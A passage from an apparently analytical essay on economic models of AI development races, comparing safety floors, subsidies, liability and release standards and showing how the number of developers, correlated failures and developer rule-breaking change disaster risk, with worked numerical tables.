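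| Equal firms sharing 100 units | Risk with a 25% share | Left for speed | Risk with 12.5 units each | Left for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 75 | 44% | 75 |
| 4 | 62% | 75 | 44% | 50 |
| 8 | 76% | 75 | 44% | 0 |

With two firms the rules are identical. With eight, the share rule leaves each firm only about 3 units for safety, and the risk rises to 76%. The fixed amount keeps the risk at 44%. It also slows the race, because a larger part of the pool goes to safety each time a firm splits. Under the fixed amount, though, eight firms can comply only by spending nothing on speed, and a ninth could not comply at all, so the rule would also limit the number of competitors. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbent firms, and that objection would apply especially to a floor set as an amount.

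The comparison depends on whether each firm has to do its own safety work. If every firm could use the others' results, the risk would depend on the industry's total safety spending instead of each firm's own. The share rule would then keep that total at 25 units and the risk at 29% for any number of firms, while the fixed amount would lower the risk from 29% with two firms to 9% with eight. Some safety research can be shared this way, such as a published method for testing models. But testing a particular model for dangerous behavior helps mainly the firm that built it, and each additional firm has to test its own.

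A fixed amount also goes out of date quickly. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, an amount equal to 25% of a lab's computing power at the start of the race is only about 3% of the lab's computing power 18 months later. A regulator could deal with both problems by requiring the larger of a share and an amount, and raising the amount as computing power grows.

Paying firms for safety instead of requiring it can lead to another kind of offsetting. Suppose a firm already spends 10 units on safety and receives a grant of 5 that it may use only for safety. It can spend the grant on safety and move 5 units of its own money from safety to speed. The grant then has the same effect as unrestricted cash. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, although with few firms they can also make the race safer. In the UChicago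 Harris account, Dziuda therefore favored both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities.

In this model, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could make the race safer even though it would add a competitor, because it could lead private firms to behave more cautiously. The prediction that more competitors mean more danger applies to competitors that want to win as much as the others do.

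### Safety gains that states spend on performance

Offsetting was part of the theory of technology races before Gan's paper. If safety work becomes more effective, a state can keep the extra safety or use it to take risks with a more powerful system.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the extra risk that states take in response to safer technology can outweigh the safety gain. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a cautious version, or use a more powerful version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. Making a version safer directly reduces risk, but it can also lead a state to use a more dangerous version than it would have chosen before, which the paper calls risk compensation.

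The total risk can rise when a discovery makes the powerful version safer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the powerful version has a 40% chance, and a state chooses the cautious one. A discovery then halves the powerful version's risk to 20%. If that is low enough for the state to switch, the total risk rises from 5% to 20%. If the discovery instead reduced the powerful version's risk to 3%, switching would make everyone safer.

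A state that hates its rival enough might have used the powerful version from the start. For that state, the first discovery cuts the risk from 40% to 20%. This explains the paper's surprising finding that safety improvements are more reliable in more hostile races. They can backfire only when a state has been holding back, because it can then switch to a more dangerous option.

Gan's labs offset a quarter to a third of the safety gain, while these states can offset more than all of it. The difference arises mostly because the labs can only adjust their speed gradually, up to a ceiling, while a state can switch abruptly to another version of a technology.

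A minimum that applied to results instead of effort would prevent the jump. If the law prohibited any version with a disaster risk above 10%, the first discovery would change nothing, because the powerful version would still be illegal at 20%. The floor f in the 2013 model applies to results, so a developer cannot offset it by being faster. A floor on safety spending does not prevent this, but spending is much easier to measure.

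### Pacing without a regulator

Firms may also keep a safe pace without any rule. This became a practical question in September 2026, when Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development and, according to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of other American AI companies voiced support. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep each other from outpacing safety research only if outpacing it is dangerous enough.

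A safety rule can slow firms down or speed them up, depending on what it improves. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race and by 10% if they keep pace with safety research, which advances at half their top speed. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard jumps to a constant level as soon as the firms get ahead of safety research. Racing adds ten percentage points to their growth, so they are better off keeping pace only if the hazard is above 10% a year.

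If racing carries a hazard of 15% a year, both firms prefer pacing, which carries no risk in this model. A rule that makes racing half as dangerous cuts the hazard to 7.5%, and racing becomes the more profitable choice for both firms. Their response more than offsets the rule's safety benefit, because an industry that could have had no risk now has a risk of 7.5% a year.

A rule that speeds up safety research has the opposite effect. If safety advances at 70% of the firms' top speed instead of half, pacing gives them 14% growth, and racing adds only six percentage points. They then prefer pacing even at a hazard of 7.5%. Fudenberg and Koh find more generally that faster safety progress favors pacing. But even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, racing may still be an equilibrium if the hazard is low enough, because a firm that expects its rival to race may do best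 by racing too.

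## When every developer adds its own chance of disaster

In the 2013 model, a floor f keeps disaster risk at or below 1 − f because only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that this assumption holds only if the first superintelligent AI can defeat any later one or prevent its creation. If it can't, developers that finish later could also cause a catastrophe.

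Suppose that any of n developers can cause a catastrophe by itself, and that each exactly meets the floor. Suppose also that their failures are independent, so one developer's failure says nothing about another's. The world avoids disaster only if all n developers are safe, which has probability fⁿ. The disaster risk is therefore

1 − fⁿ.

The total risk of disaster rises with the number of developers, n, even if none of them breaks the rule or cuts safety. Keeping the total risk at a chosen level R requires a minimum safety level of (1 − R)^(1/n), which also rises with n.

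| Number of developers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk if each has a 1% risk | 1.00% | 1.99% | 2.97% | 4.90% | 9.56% |
| Risk allowed to each if the total is to stay at 3% | 3.00% | 1.51% | 1.01% | 0.61% | 0.30% |

A regulator who set the floor at 99% for three developers would have to raise it to about 99.7% for ten to keep the total risk the same, so each new entrant would mean a stricter rule for everyone already in the race. The stricter standard is also harder to verify. If trials were realistic and independent, a developer would need about 300 without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below 1%, and about 1,000 to show that it was below 0.3%.

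The formula assumes that each developer adds risk regardless of how much development it does. If a company with a 1% risk splits into two halves with a 0.5% risk each, the total stays at about 1%. But a safety floor of 99% would allow each half a 1% risk. The halves might let their risk rise to that level if the split shifts spending toward speed, as it does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

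### Failures that come together

Developers that use the same training methods may share the same flaws. If they all fail or succeed together, extra developers add no risk, and the total stays at 1 − f, the risk from one developer. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, measure how closely the risks are linked with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent risks and 1 for identical ones. With two firms, the chance that at least one is unsafe is ρ(1 − f) + (1 − ρ)(1 − f²).

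One way to extend this to n developers is to assume that they all share a single fate with probability ρ and are otherwise independent, which replaces f² with fⁿ. With a floor of 99%, the total risk is then:

| Correlation | 1 developer | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 2.97% | 4.90% | 9.56% |
| 0.5 | 1.00% | 1.99% | 2.95% | 5.28% |
| 0.9 | 1.00% | 1.20% | 1.39% | 1.86% |
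| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

How strict the safety floor must be depends heavily on the correlation between developers' failures. To keep the total risk at 3% with ten developers, a regulator could allow each a risk of 0.30% if failures were independent, 0.56% at a correlation of 0.5, and 3% if all the systems were effectively the same. Nobody has measured this correlation for catastrophic failures, so a cautious regulator would have to assume it is low.

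Similar technologies also change firms' incentives. Choi and colleagues model when firms release AI and find that more correlated risks can make a "race to the bottom" more likely, in which both firms release early although they would jointly earn more by waiting. The firm that releases first keeps the larger market share, but this helps only if its rival later has a safe product to offer. If each technology has a 40% chance of being unsafe, there is a 36% chance that both are safe when the risks are independent and a 60% chance when they are identical. Being first is therefore worth more when the technologies are alike. At higher levels of risk, similarity can have the opposite effect, because each firm would like the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

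### Do developers take more care?

In the 2013 model, enmity determines whether a developer takes more care when its AI could cause a disaster even after losing the race. At full enmity (e = 1), a losing team gets nothing whether or not a disaster follows, so it has no reason to make its losing system safer. Every team therefore chooses the same safety level as when only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. With no information, μ = 1 and a floor of 0.2, five teams all choose the minimum safety level. The risk of disaster is then 80% if only the winner's AI can cause one, but 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, if every team's AI can.

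At lower enmity, teams become more careful when each adds its own risk, because even a losing team benefits if disaster is avoided. With three teams, an enmity of e = 0.8 and no minimum safety level, each team raises its safety level from 0.42 to 0.58. The total risk still rises from 58% to 80%, because avoiding disaster now requires all three teams to be safe.

The effect can be stronger if developers can choose not to build at all. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, two sides each decide whether to build or pause. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −9, mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium once the risk of disaster exceeds 10%. Mutual building remains an equilibrium, because a side that pauses alone loses the race without making its rival any safer. The author adds in a comment that this can change if the loser's AI is also dangerous. With the same payoffs, if each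 side's AI carries an equal and independent risk of disaster, mutual pausing is the only equilibrium once that risk exceeds about 11%.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use independent risks as their base case and compare them with a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, and a disaster harms all of them. Under both assumptions, giving one of two developers cheap enough computing power brings the risk close to zero, because its rival can hardly compete and the favored developer can devote enough computing power to safety. Smaller subsidies, however, can raise the risk. Several of the paper's other results depend on which assumption holds, so the choice of assumption affects policy as well as the size of the risk.

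Safety measures that cost money create another problem, even without a race. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, consider computers on a network where a single unprotected machine can let an attacker into all the others. Protection stops attacks that enter through the owner's own machine but not those that spread from elsewhere. If no one else is protected, it is worth

pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

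to the owner, where p is the chance of an attack through the owner's own machine, L is the loss, and q is the chance that an attack spreads from any given unprotected machine.

For example, let p = 0.1, L = 1,000 and q = 0.2. Protection is worth 100 to an owner if everyone else has it. If nobody else does, it is worth 80 with two owners but only 13 with ten, because the owner would probably suffer the loss anyway. At a price of 50, ten owners could therefore settle on full protection or on none. A mandatory standard would make all ten protect themselves, and none would then want to stop. Kunreuther and Heal see this kind of contamination as a reason for well-enforced standards.

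The result depends on one failure being able to harm everyone. In the paper's main example, airlines decide whether to screen luggage for bombs, and a bag transferred from another airline can destroy only one plane. The danger each airline faces from the others then falls slightly as the number of airlines grows. An AI catastrophe would be more like the computer network, where one failure can harm everyone.

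### More labs, each moving more slowly

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a version of its race in which each lab brings its own hazard. Each lab carries a third of the hazard that three labs would create together, instead of 1/n of a common total as in the main version. The racing hurdle that a month of delay must clear becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/n)Π/(Π + nB).

If the prize Π is three times the value B of every surviving lab, the hurdle is highest with three labs. With more labs, each lab's expected share of the prize becomes small compared with B, so winning matters less and the labs slow down.

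Gan reports that the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five. In the table, the three-lab row is the starting scenario, and the risks in the other rows are new approximate calculations from the same equations and published values.

| Labs | Racing hurdle per month | Research share | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
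| 4 | 8.0% | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 34% | 87% |

Labs move at the same speed in a two-lab race as in a five-lab race, but five labs create 2.5 times as much hazard. Beyond three labs, risk rises only because there are more of them, whereas in the main version it rose only because the labs behaved differently. This is a numerical result for these cases, and Gan does not claim it holds in general.

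A limit on speed therefore loses one of its advantages, which was that the risk didn't depend on the number of labs. With a fixed hazard per lab, limiting every lab to 10% research gives a risk of about 39% with two labs, 52% with three and 71% with five.

### Well-meaning developers who misjudge the risk

Adding developers can be dangerous even if none of them wants to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing how to make a dangerous virus. All want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with some error. If the action is harmful and each of the n people has a probability p of mistakenly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This has the same form as 1 − fⁿ, with errors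 of judgment in place of technical failures.

In one example, an action has a true value of −1, and people's estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly act 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action is taken.

The same could happen with a safety floor if developers judge their own compliance. Each might sincerely try to meet the standard, but the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will release a dangerous system after overestimating its safety.

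Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be if they can't communicate. When harmful and beneficial actions are equally likely, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero. With two people, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, the threshold is 1. This threshold rises with n, as does the floor needed to keep total risk constant.

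Deciding by majority vote lowers the risk. With five people and the same 16% error rate, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 58%, but a majority would vote for the harmful action only about 3% of the time. This assumes that their errors are independent and that the losing side accepts the result. As an example of such restraint, Bostrom and colleagues cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until scientists at a conference in February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines. A race makes it harder for developers to defer to the group, because a developer that does so may also give up the prize.

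### Could developers protect against one another's failures?

So far, each added developer has counted only as another source of danger, but it might also find flaws in its rivals' systems or help contain a failure. Bostrom and colleagues discuss cases in which any one member of a group can block an action. In those cases, adding members lowers the chance that a harmful action goes through instead of raising it, but it also makes a beneficial action more likely to be blocked.

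A simple extension of 1 − fⁿ shows how good this protection would have to be. Suppose that each developer still has an independent 1% chance of failing, and that every developer whose own system is safe has some chance of stopping any given failure elsewhere. These chances are also independent. The total risk is then:

| Chance that a safe developer stops a given failure | 1 developer | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
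|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 2.97% | 4.90% | 9.56% |
| 5% | 1.00% | 2.68% | 4.01% | 6.14% |
| 20% | 1.00% | 1.91% | 2.04% | 1.36% |
| 50% | 1.00% | 0.76% | 0.32% | 0.02% |

Adding an nth developer lowers the risk only if its chance of stopping another developer's failure is above roughly 1/n. A second developer would have to stop about half of the first one's failures to make up for the danger it adds, but a tenth would need to stop only about one in ten of the others' failures. If the chance is 20%, the risk therefore rises until there are four or five developers and then falls.

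*Multidefender Security Games* (2015) finds a similar pattern for a different reason. It models networks, including power grids, in which several defenders each protect many targets. When the targets depend heavily on one another, splitting them among a moderate number of defenders leads to serious underinvestment in security, but splitting them among many more can bring the result close to optimal. When the targets depend only weakly on one another, adding defenders tends to cause overspending on security.

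A race model that included mutual protection would need to account for how far apart the developers are, since a rival a year behind may have nothing that can contain the leader's AI. It would also need to account for who pays for the defense. Developers who bear the full cost of protecting others but get only part of the benefit spend less on it than would be best for everyone. Developers also have a commercial reason to report nonexistent dangers in a rival's product.

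The model would also need to include correlation between failures, whose effect reverses when developers can protect each other. Without mutual protection, ten identical systems that each have a 1% chance of failure carry a total risk of 1%, compared with 9.56% for ten independent ones. If each safe developer can stop half of all failures elsewhere, the total risk falls to 0.02% for independent systems but stays at 1% for identical ones, because they all fail together and no safe developer is left to stop the failure.

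But a firm can learn from a rival's accident only if their technologies are somewhat similar. In Choi and colleagues' model, if each technology has a 1% chance of being unsafe and the correlation is 0.5, seeing a rival's system fail raises a firm's estimate of its own risk to about 50%. If the risks were independent, the estimate would stay at 1%. The warning is useful only if the first failure is survivable. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm.

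## Minimum levels at release and along the supply chain

A firm may want to release its AI first to win customers, or wait because it might learn from a rival's failure. A minimum safety level that applies at release changes this tradeoff. If one company builds a model and another turns it into a product, the result also depends on which of them has to meet the minimum.

### Releasing early for fear that a rival will

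In a preemption game, each player would rather wait but acts early because it would lose out if a rival acted first. Choi and colleagues study a two-period preemption game between two firms, each with an AI system that may be unsafe. A safe system earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one causes a catastrophe for which the firm owes L in legal liability. If both firms are in the market, they split these amounts.

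A firm that releases in the first period learns whether its system is safe and withdraws it if not. A firm that waits can test its system privately and watch what happens to its rival. The tests never raise a false alarm but may miss a danger.

For example, suppose there is a 52% chance that the systems are unsafe, they share all their flaws, L is 1, a firm that releases a safe system first keeps 80% of the market after its rival arrives, and the tests catch everything. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give these payoffs:

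| Payoff to a firm | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.220 | 0.344 |
| Firm waits | 0.096 | 0.240 |

Each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, so both do and earn 0.22, although they would earn 0.24 if both waited. The public fares much worse because early release causes a catastrophe 52% of the time, which waiting for the test results would have prevented.

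With the other numbers unchanged, this race to the bottom is the only equilibrium if the chance that the systems are unsafe is between 50% and about 57%. Between about 57% and 62%, there are two equilibria, one in which both firms release early and one in which both wait, so the firms may release early only because each expects the other to. Above about 62%, both firms wait. Below 50%, they would release early even if they could coordinate.

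Poor tests can cause the opposite problem, in which each firm waits for the other to take the risk. Suppose the chance of an unsafe system is 60%, tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, and the early firm keeps only 60% of the market. Each firm would earn 0.100 if both released early, but each does better by waiting, so both wait and earn 0.092. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. The chance of a catastrophe is about 22% if both wait and 60% if both release early. They find that waiting is best for society if the harm is large enough and later benefits don't count for much more than earlier ones.

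A floor at release would stop the race in the first example. Before testing, a system has a safety level of only 0.48, so a floor of 0.9 rules out early release, and each firm earns 0.24 instead of 0.22. But firms can meet the floor only if the tests are accurate enough. If tests caught 90% of unsafe systems, a system that passed would still have a 9.8% chance of being unsafe, just under the 10% the floor allows. If tests caught only 80%, that chance would be 17.8%, and the floor would in effect ban release.

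Higher liability could also end this race. Waiting would become an equilibrium if L rose from 1 to above 1.2, and the only equilibrium if L rose above about 1.5. Liability works here because only a firm that releases an unsafe system pays it.

### A catastrophe cost that drops out of the decision

A catastrophe that hurts every developer equally may not deter any of them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two developers that could each deploy AGI at any moment. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and D the damage that a catastrophe does to each developer. If the winner takes everything and the safety level is s, the developer that deploys first expects

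sV − (1 − s)D − I,

and the other expects −(1 − s)D. The difference is sV − I. Since D has canceled out, each developer prefers to be first whenever V is above I/s, however terrible the catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected payoff for the first developer only if V is above (I + (1 − s)D)/s. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because developers deploy there even though they expect to lose by it.

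Setting a minimum for s narrows this region. The table uses I = 1 and D = 20, and its last column counts the damage to both developers.

| Safety level at deployment | Developers deploy if V is above | First developer gains if V is above | Both together gain if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 2.11 | 3.16 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

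The region disappears only when safety is total. A higher minimum safety level also slightly lowers the value of V at which developers deploy, because the prize is more likely to be worth having. At V = 1.1, they would not deploy with a safety level of 0.80 but would with 0.95, and the first developer's expected loss would be about 1.

D cancels out because Tan assumes that if one developer holds back, the other deploys at the same safety level, so waiting protects nobody. If both waited, they could use the time for safety research, and D would matter again. In Tan's model, reaching a safety level of 0.95 takes nearly twice as much research time as reaching 0.80. Suppose V = 5 and each developer has an even chance of being first. Ignoring losses from delay, each developer's expected payoff is −2.5 if deployment happens at 0.80 and about 0.9 if it happens at 0.95. Neither can get the higher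 payoff by waiting alone, but an enforced minimum of 0.95 would make both wait.

This also explains why other models find that a large enough catastrophe does deter developers. Tan cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Developers in that model choose before the race begins, when one can still respond to the other's restraint by holding back too.

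D matters again, with the opposite effect, if a developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it estimates its own safety level at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.7. With D = 20, it believes that deploying first reduces its expected damage by 4, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The greater the possible catastrophe, the more such a developer hurries. A floor of 0.85 that it trusted the rival to meet would reduce the premium to 1. This may be one of the better arguments for a floor when every company in the race believes it is more responsible than its rivals.

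Tan says that the cancellation holds for any number of developers but doesn't work out the general case. D does cancel if every developer suffers the same damage, but the number of developers can still matter. Suppose the latecomers split 20% of the prize. With I = 1 and s = 0.8, two developers deploy once V is above 2.08. With five developers, the threshold falls to 1.67 because each latecomer's share is smaller. In a strict winner-takes-all race, latecomers get nothing, so the threshold is the same for any n.

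### A minimum quality for release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a draft marked as preliminary, compares a minimum quality for release with a fixed waiting period. Two firms improve their systems over time, with diminishing returns, and a better system does less harm. The first to release gets a share α of the market. In the main example, α is 70%, quality at time t is 1 − e^(−t), the harm from a system is the square of its shortfall from perfect quality, and firms discount the future at 10% per unit of time.

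A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, when quality is 0.91. With two firms, releasing first becomes as attractive as releasing second at time 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. One firm therefore releases at 0.38 and the other at 2.40. Qi concludes that both release at 0.38, but then each would get half the market for a poor product and would earn more by waiting. The correction also weakens some of Qi's evidence, because Qi takes the release of four frontier models within days of each other in November 2025 as confirmation, while the corrected model predicts releases far apart.

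The main result about quality standards still holds. Qi puts the best release date for society at 2.64, when quality is 0.93. If the law requires that quality, both firms release as soon as they reach it, since neither gains by waiting longer. A tax equal to the harm delays the first release only from 0.38 to 0.78, because firms still want to be first.

With the corrected release dates, a weaker standard can increase total harm even if it binds, although Qi also claims that any such standard is better than none. Suppose the minimum is 0.48. The first firm has to improve its system, but the second no longer finds it worthwhile to wait until 2.40 while its rival sells a passable product to most of the market. Both release at 0.48. Total harm rises from 0.47 to 0.54 because the second system adds more harm than the improvement in the first removes. In this example, standards between about 0.46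 and 0.51 increase total harm, and higher ones reduce it.

With more than two firms, Qi keeps the leader's share fixed at α and splits the rest among the others. Coming second is worth less as the number of firms, n, grows, so the first release comes earlier. The table gives the quality of the first system released, calculated from Qi's equations.

| Firms | No minimum | Minimum of 0.20 | Minimum of 0.93 |
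|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Once a quality threshold binds, the first release date no longer depends on the number of firms. Adding firms only strengthens the incentive to release early, so a threshold that binds for two firms also binds for any larger number. The threshold of 0.20 has no effect with two firms but determines the first release date with three or more.

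Even without a threshold, the result that more firms mean earlier release depends on holding the leader's market share fixed. A leader with 70% of the market sells 2.3 times as much as its follower in a two-firm race, but 21 times as much as each follower in a ten-firm race. If the leader instead always sells 2.3 times as much as each follower, the advantage of being first over being second stays the same, and the first release comes at 0.38 for any n.

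In Qi's model, total harm grows with the number of firms even if the release date is fixed. The model counts the harm from each system separately, so ten firms that all release at the threshold do five times as much harm as two. A threshold on each release therefore does not stop the danger from adding up across developers.

### A required waiting period

Qi claims that a mandatory wait between announcement and release makes AI less safe if the firm has to stop development when it announces. With a wait of 0.2, for example, the leading firm in Qi's model announces at 0.18 instead of 0.38 so that it can still release at 0.38. Because development stops earlier, its system has a quality of 0.17 instead of 0.32.

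Qi's own proof leads to a different answer. The wait delays both firms' income by the same amount, so it reduces both payoffs by the same proportion. Qi correctly divides out this common factor, which leaves the original condition for when to announce. The leading firm therefore announces at 0.38, as before, and releases at 0.58, which delays the product without changing its quality.

Firms announce earlier if they can keep improving their systems during the wait, but this is harmless. The leading firm announces at 0.18, keeps working, and releases at 0.38 with the usual quality of 0.32. Contrary to Qi's expectation for this case, the wait improves quality only if it is longer than 0.38, when it acts as a minimum development time.

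A freeze could still lower quality if something outside the model fixed the release date. For example, a firm that wanted to launch at the same time as a foreign rival that faced no waiting period would have to freeze its system earlier. Qi's warning is therefore plausible in some markets, but the model does not support it as a general objection to review periods.

In practice, a minimum quality standard can be hard to tell apart from a mandatory delay. Qi treats the European Union's AI Act as a minimum quality standard and China's filing system, which requires a security assessment before a generative AI service is released, as a mandatory delay. But work on the AI Act's technical standards has fallen behind schedule, and Qi notes that a standard nobody can define precisely may act as a delay. China's assessment could also act as a minimum quality standard if it rejects unsafe systems.

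### A floor on the specialist alone

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a game between two companies. A developer first raises a general model to some level of safety, then a specialist adapts it for a use such as medical screening and raises its safety further. Safety is an amount that can exceed 1, not a probability. Safer products earn more, and the companies agree how to split the revenue before either starts work.

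Suppose the two companies split revenue equally, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half the revenue from it, so each adds 0.25 and the product's safety level reaches 0.50. The table shows how minimum safety levels change this result.

| Floor | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
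|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the developer, 1.00 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.40 on the specialist lowers safety by a fifth, even though the product was already above that level. The developer knows that the specialist must now reach 0.40 even without help, so it contributes nothing to safety. It still collects half the revenue and earns slightly more than before. The specialist raises safety to 0.40 alone, because a small profit is better than none, and stops there. In this example, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. The paper proves that some such range exists for every fixed split in which both companies get part of the revenue.

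A strong floor on the specialist alone doesn't reduce safety. With a floor of 1.00, the specialist would refuse to take part unless the developer contributed, so the developer contributes just enough for the specialist to take part. The product is twice as safe as it would be without a floor, but the specialist earns nothing.

With floors of 0.50 on the developer and 1.00 on the specialist, safety also doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They could not have reached this result by promise alone, because once the developer had added its 0.50, the specialist would have done best by adding only 0.25, and the developer would have foreseen this. The two floors make the promise binding. The situation resembles the race between Alpha and Beta, except that these companies are partners.

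The floors can also be too high. If the two companies have to add the same amount of safety, both are better off than without regulation as long as the final level is between 0.50 and 1.50. Above 2.00, they would lose money and abandon the product.

The paper also simulates a version with one developer and three specialists in different fields, where companies invest in performance as well as safety. Setting a minimum safety level for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields, and adding a minimum for the developer prevented this.

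### Many firms that depend on one model

The specialists in that game do not compete with each other, but the downstream firms in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) do. These firms all rely on one model provider. For example, rival travel agencies might use the same model for their customer service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking damages the agency's reputation, so each agency has a commercial reason to make its chatbot safer. The provider also has a commercial reason to improve safety, because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

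Each firm has a target for total safety work and does whatever the provider has not already done. Suppose the target is 100 units and the provider's work is worth 40 to each firm, so each firm adds 60. A downstream floor of 90 changes nothing because the total is already 100. A floor of 120 makes each firm add at most 80, because the provider does at least as much as before.

An upstream floor mostly moves safety work from the firms to their provider. If each firm's target is 100 and the provider must contribute 70, each firm adds only 30 and the total is still 100. Safety improves only if the provider's required contribution exceeds 100. This is another form of offsetting, but here the total never falls. The floor may also save money, because the provider does the work once for everyone.

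A very strict upstream floor could drive the provider out of the market. The provider's general safety data are less useful to each firm than the firm's own data, and their usefulness grows more slowly than their quantity. If usefulness grows with the square root of quantity, raising the provider's contribution from 40 to 120 takes nine times as much data. Similarly, a very strict downstream floor may lead firms not to use AI at all.

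Tsoy finds no case in which a weak floor reduces safety and attributes the difference from the earlier game to its simpler costs and its lack of direct modeling of competition and bargaining. The order of events seems especially important. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after doing its safety work, so work that saves the firms money earns the provider a higher fee even when the law fixes the final safety level. In the earlier game, the companies agree on the revenue split first, so the developer receives the same revenue whether or not it helps the specialist comply.

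In Tsoy's model, adding downstream firms has two opposing effects on safety investment. More firms divide the same market, so each sells less and has less reason to invest in safety. If their products are moderately similar and accidents fall in proportion to safety work, a firm's target drops from 100 units with two firms to 83 with five and 67 with ten. But the provider invests more as the number of firms grows, because its work benefits more customers. Total safety work per product therefore falls at first and can rise again once there are many firms.

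A downstream floor of 100 would remove the fall. It would have no effect on two firms, keep five or ten firms at 100, and still allow safety to rise if the provider eventually did more than the law required. Tsoy's model covers ordinary accidents but not catastrophic risk, so this result applies more to companies that build on frontier models than to those racing to create them.

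## Detection, penalties and developers outside the rule

The calculations so far mostly assume that no developer can go below the minimum safety level. In practice, a developer will obey the rule only if it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it, and the gain depends on how many rivals it has. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider rule-breaking, so the results below that use their 2013 model are new derivations.

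### What a secret cheater gains

Suppose no team knows any capability and a binding floor holds all n teams at f. One team then secretly drops to f − δ. It used to win with probability 1/n. Now it also wins when its best rival would otherwise have beaten it by less than δ, which adds about δ/μ. A win is worth f − δ to the cheater and a loss is worth (1 − e)f, so its expected payoff changes by

(1/n + δ/μ)(ef − δ) − ef/n.

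This is largest when

δ = (ef − μ/n)/2,

and the gain is then close to (ef − μ/n)²/(4μ). The approximation ignores races in which every rival's capability is below δ, which are too rare to matter here.

The gain rises with n because of the term μ/n. A cheater's extra danger hurts it only in races it would have won anyway, and those become rarer as rivals join, while the races it wins by cheating do not. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) describes the same pattern in other social dilemmas. If the private benefit of defecting is fixed and each actor bears only about 1/n of the harm, the temptation to defect grows with the number of actors.

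The table uses e = 1, μ = 1 and f = 0.5, and a safe win is worth 1. The last column gives the fine needed to deter cheating if a regulator can inspect one randomly chosen team per race and always recognizes a violation.

| Teams | Best secret cut | Gain from cheating | Payoff from complying | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
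| 10 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.225 | 0.051 | 0.025 | 1.01 |

Two teams would choose 0.5 without a rule, so neither wants to cheat. With ten teams, cheating raises a team's payoff by 80%.

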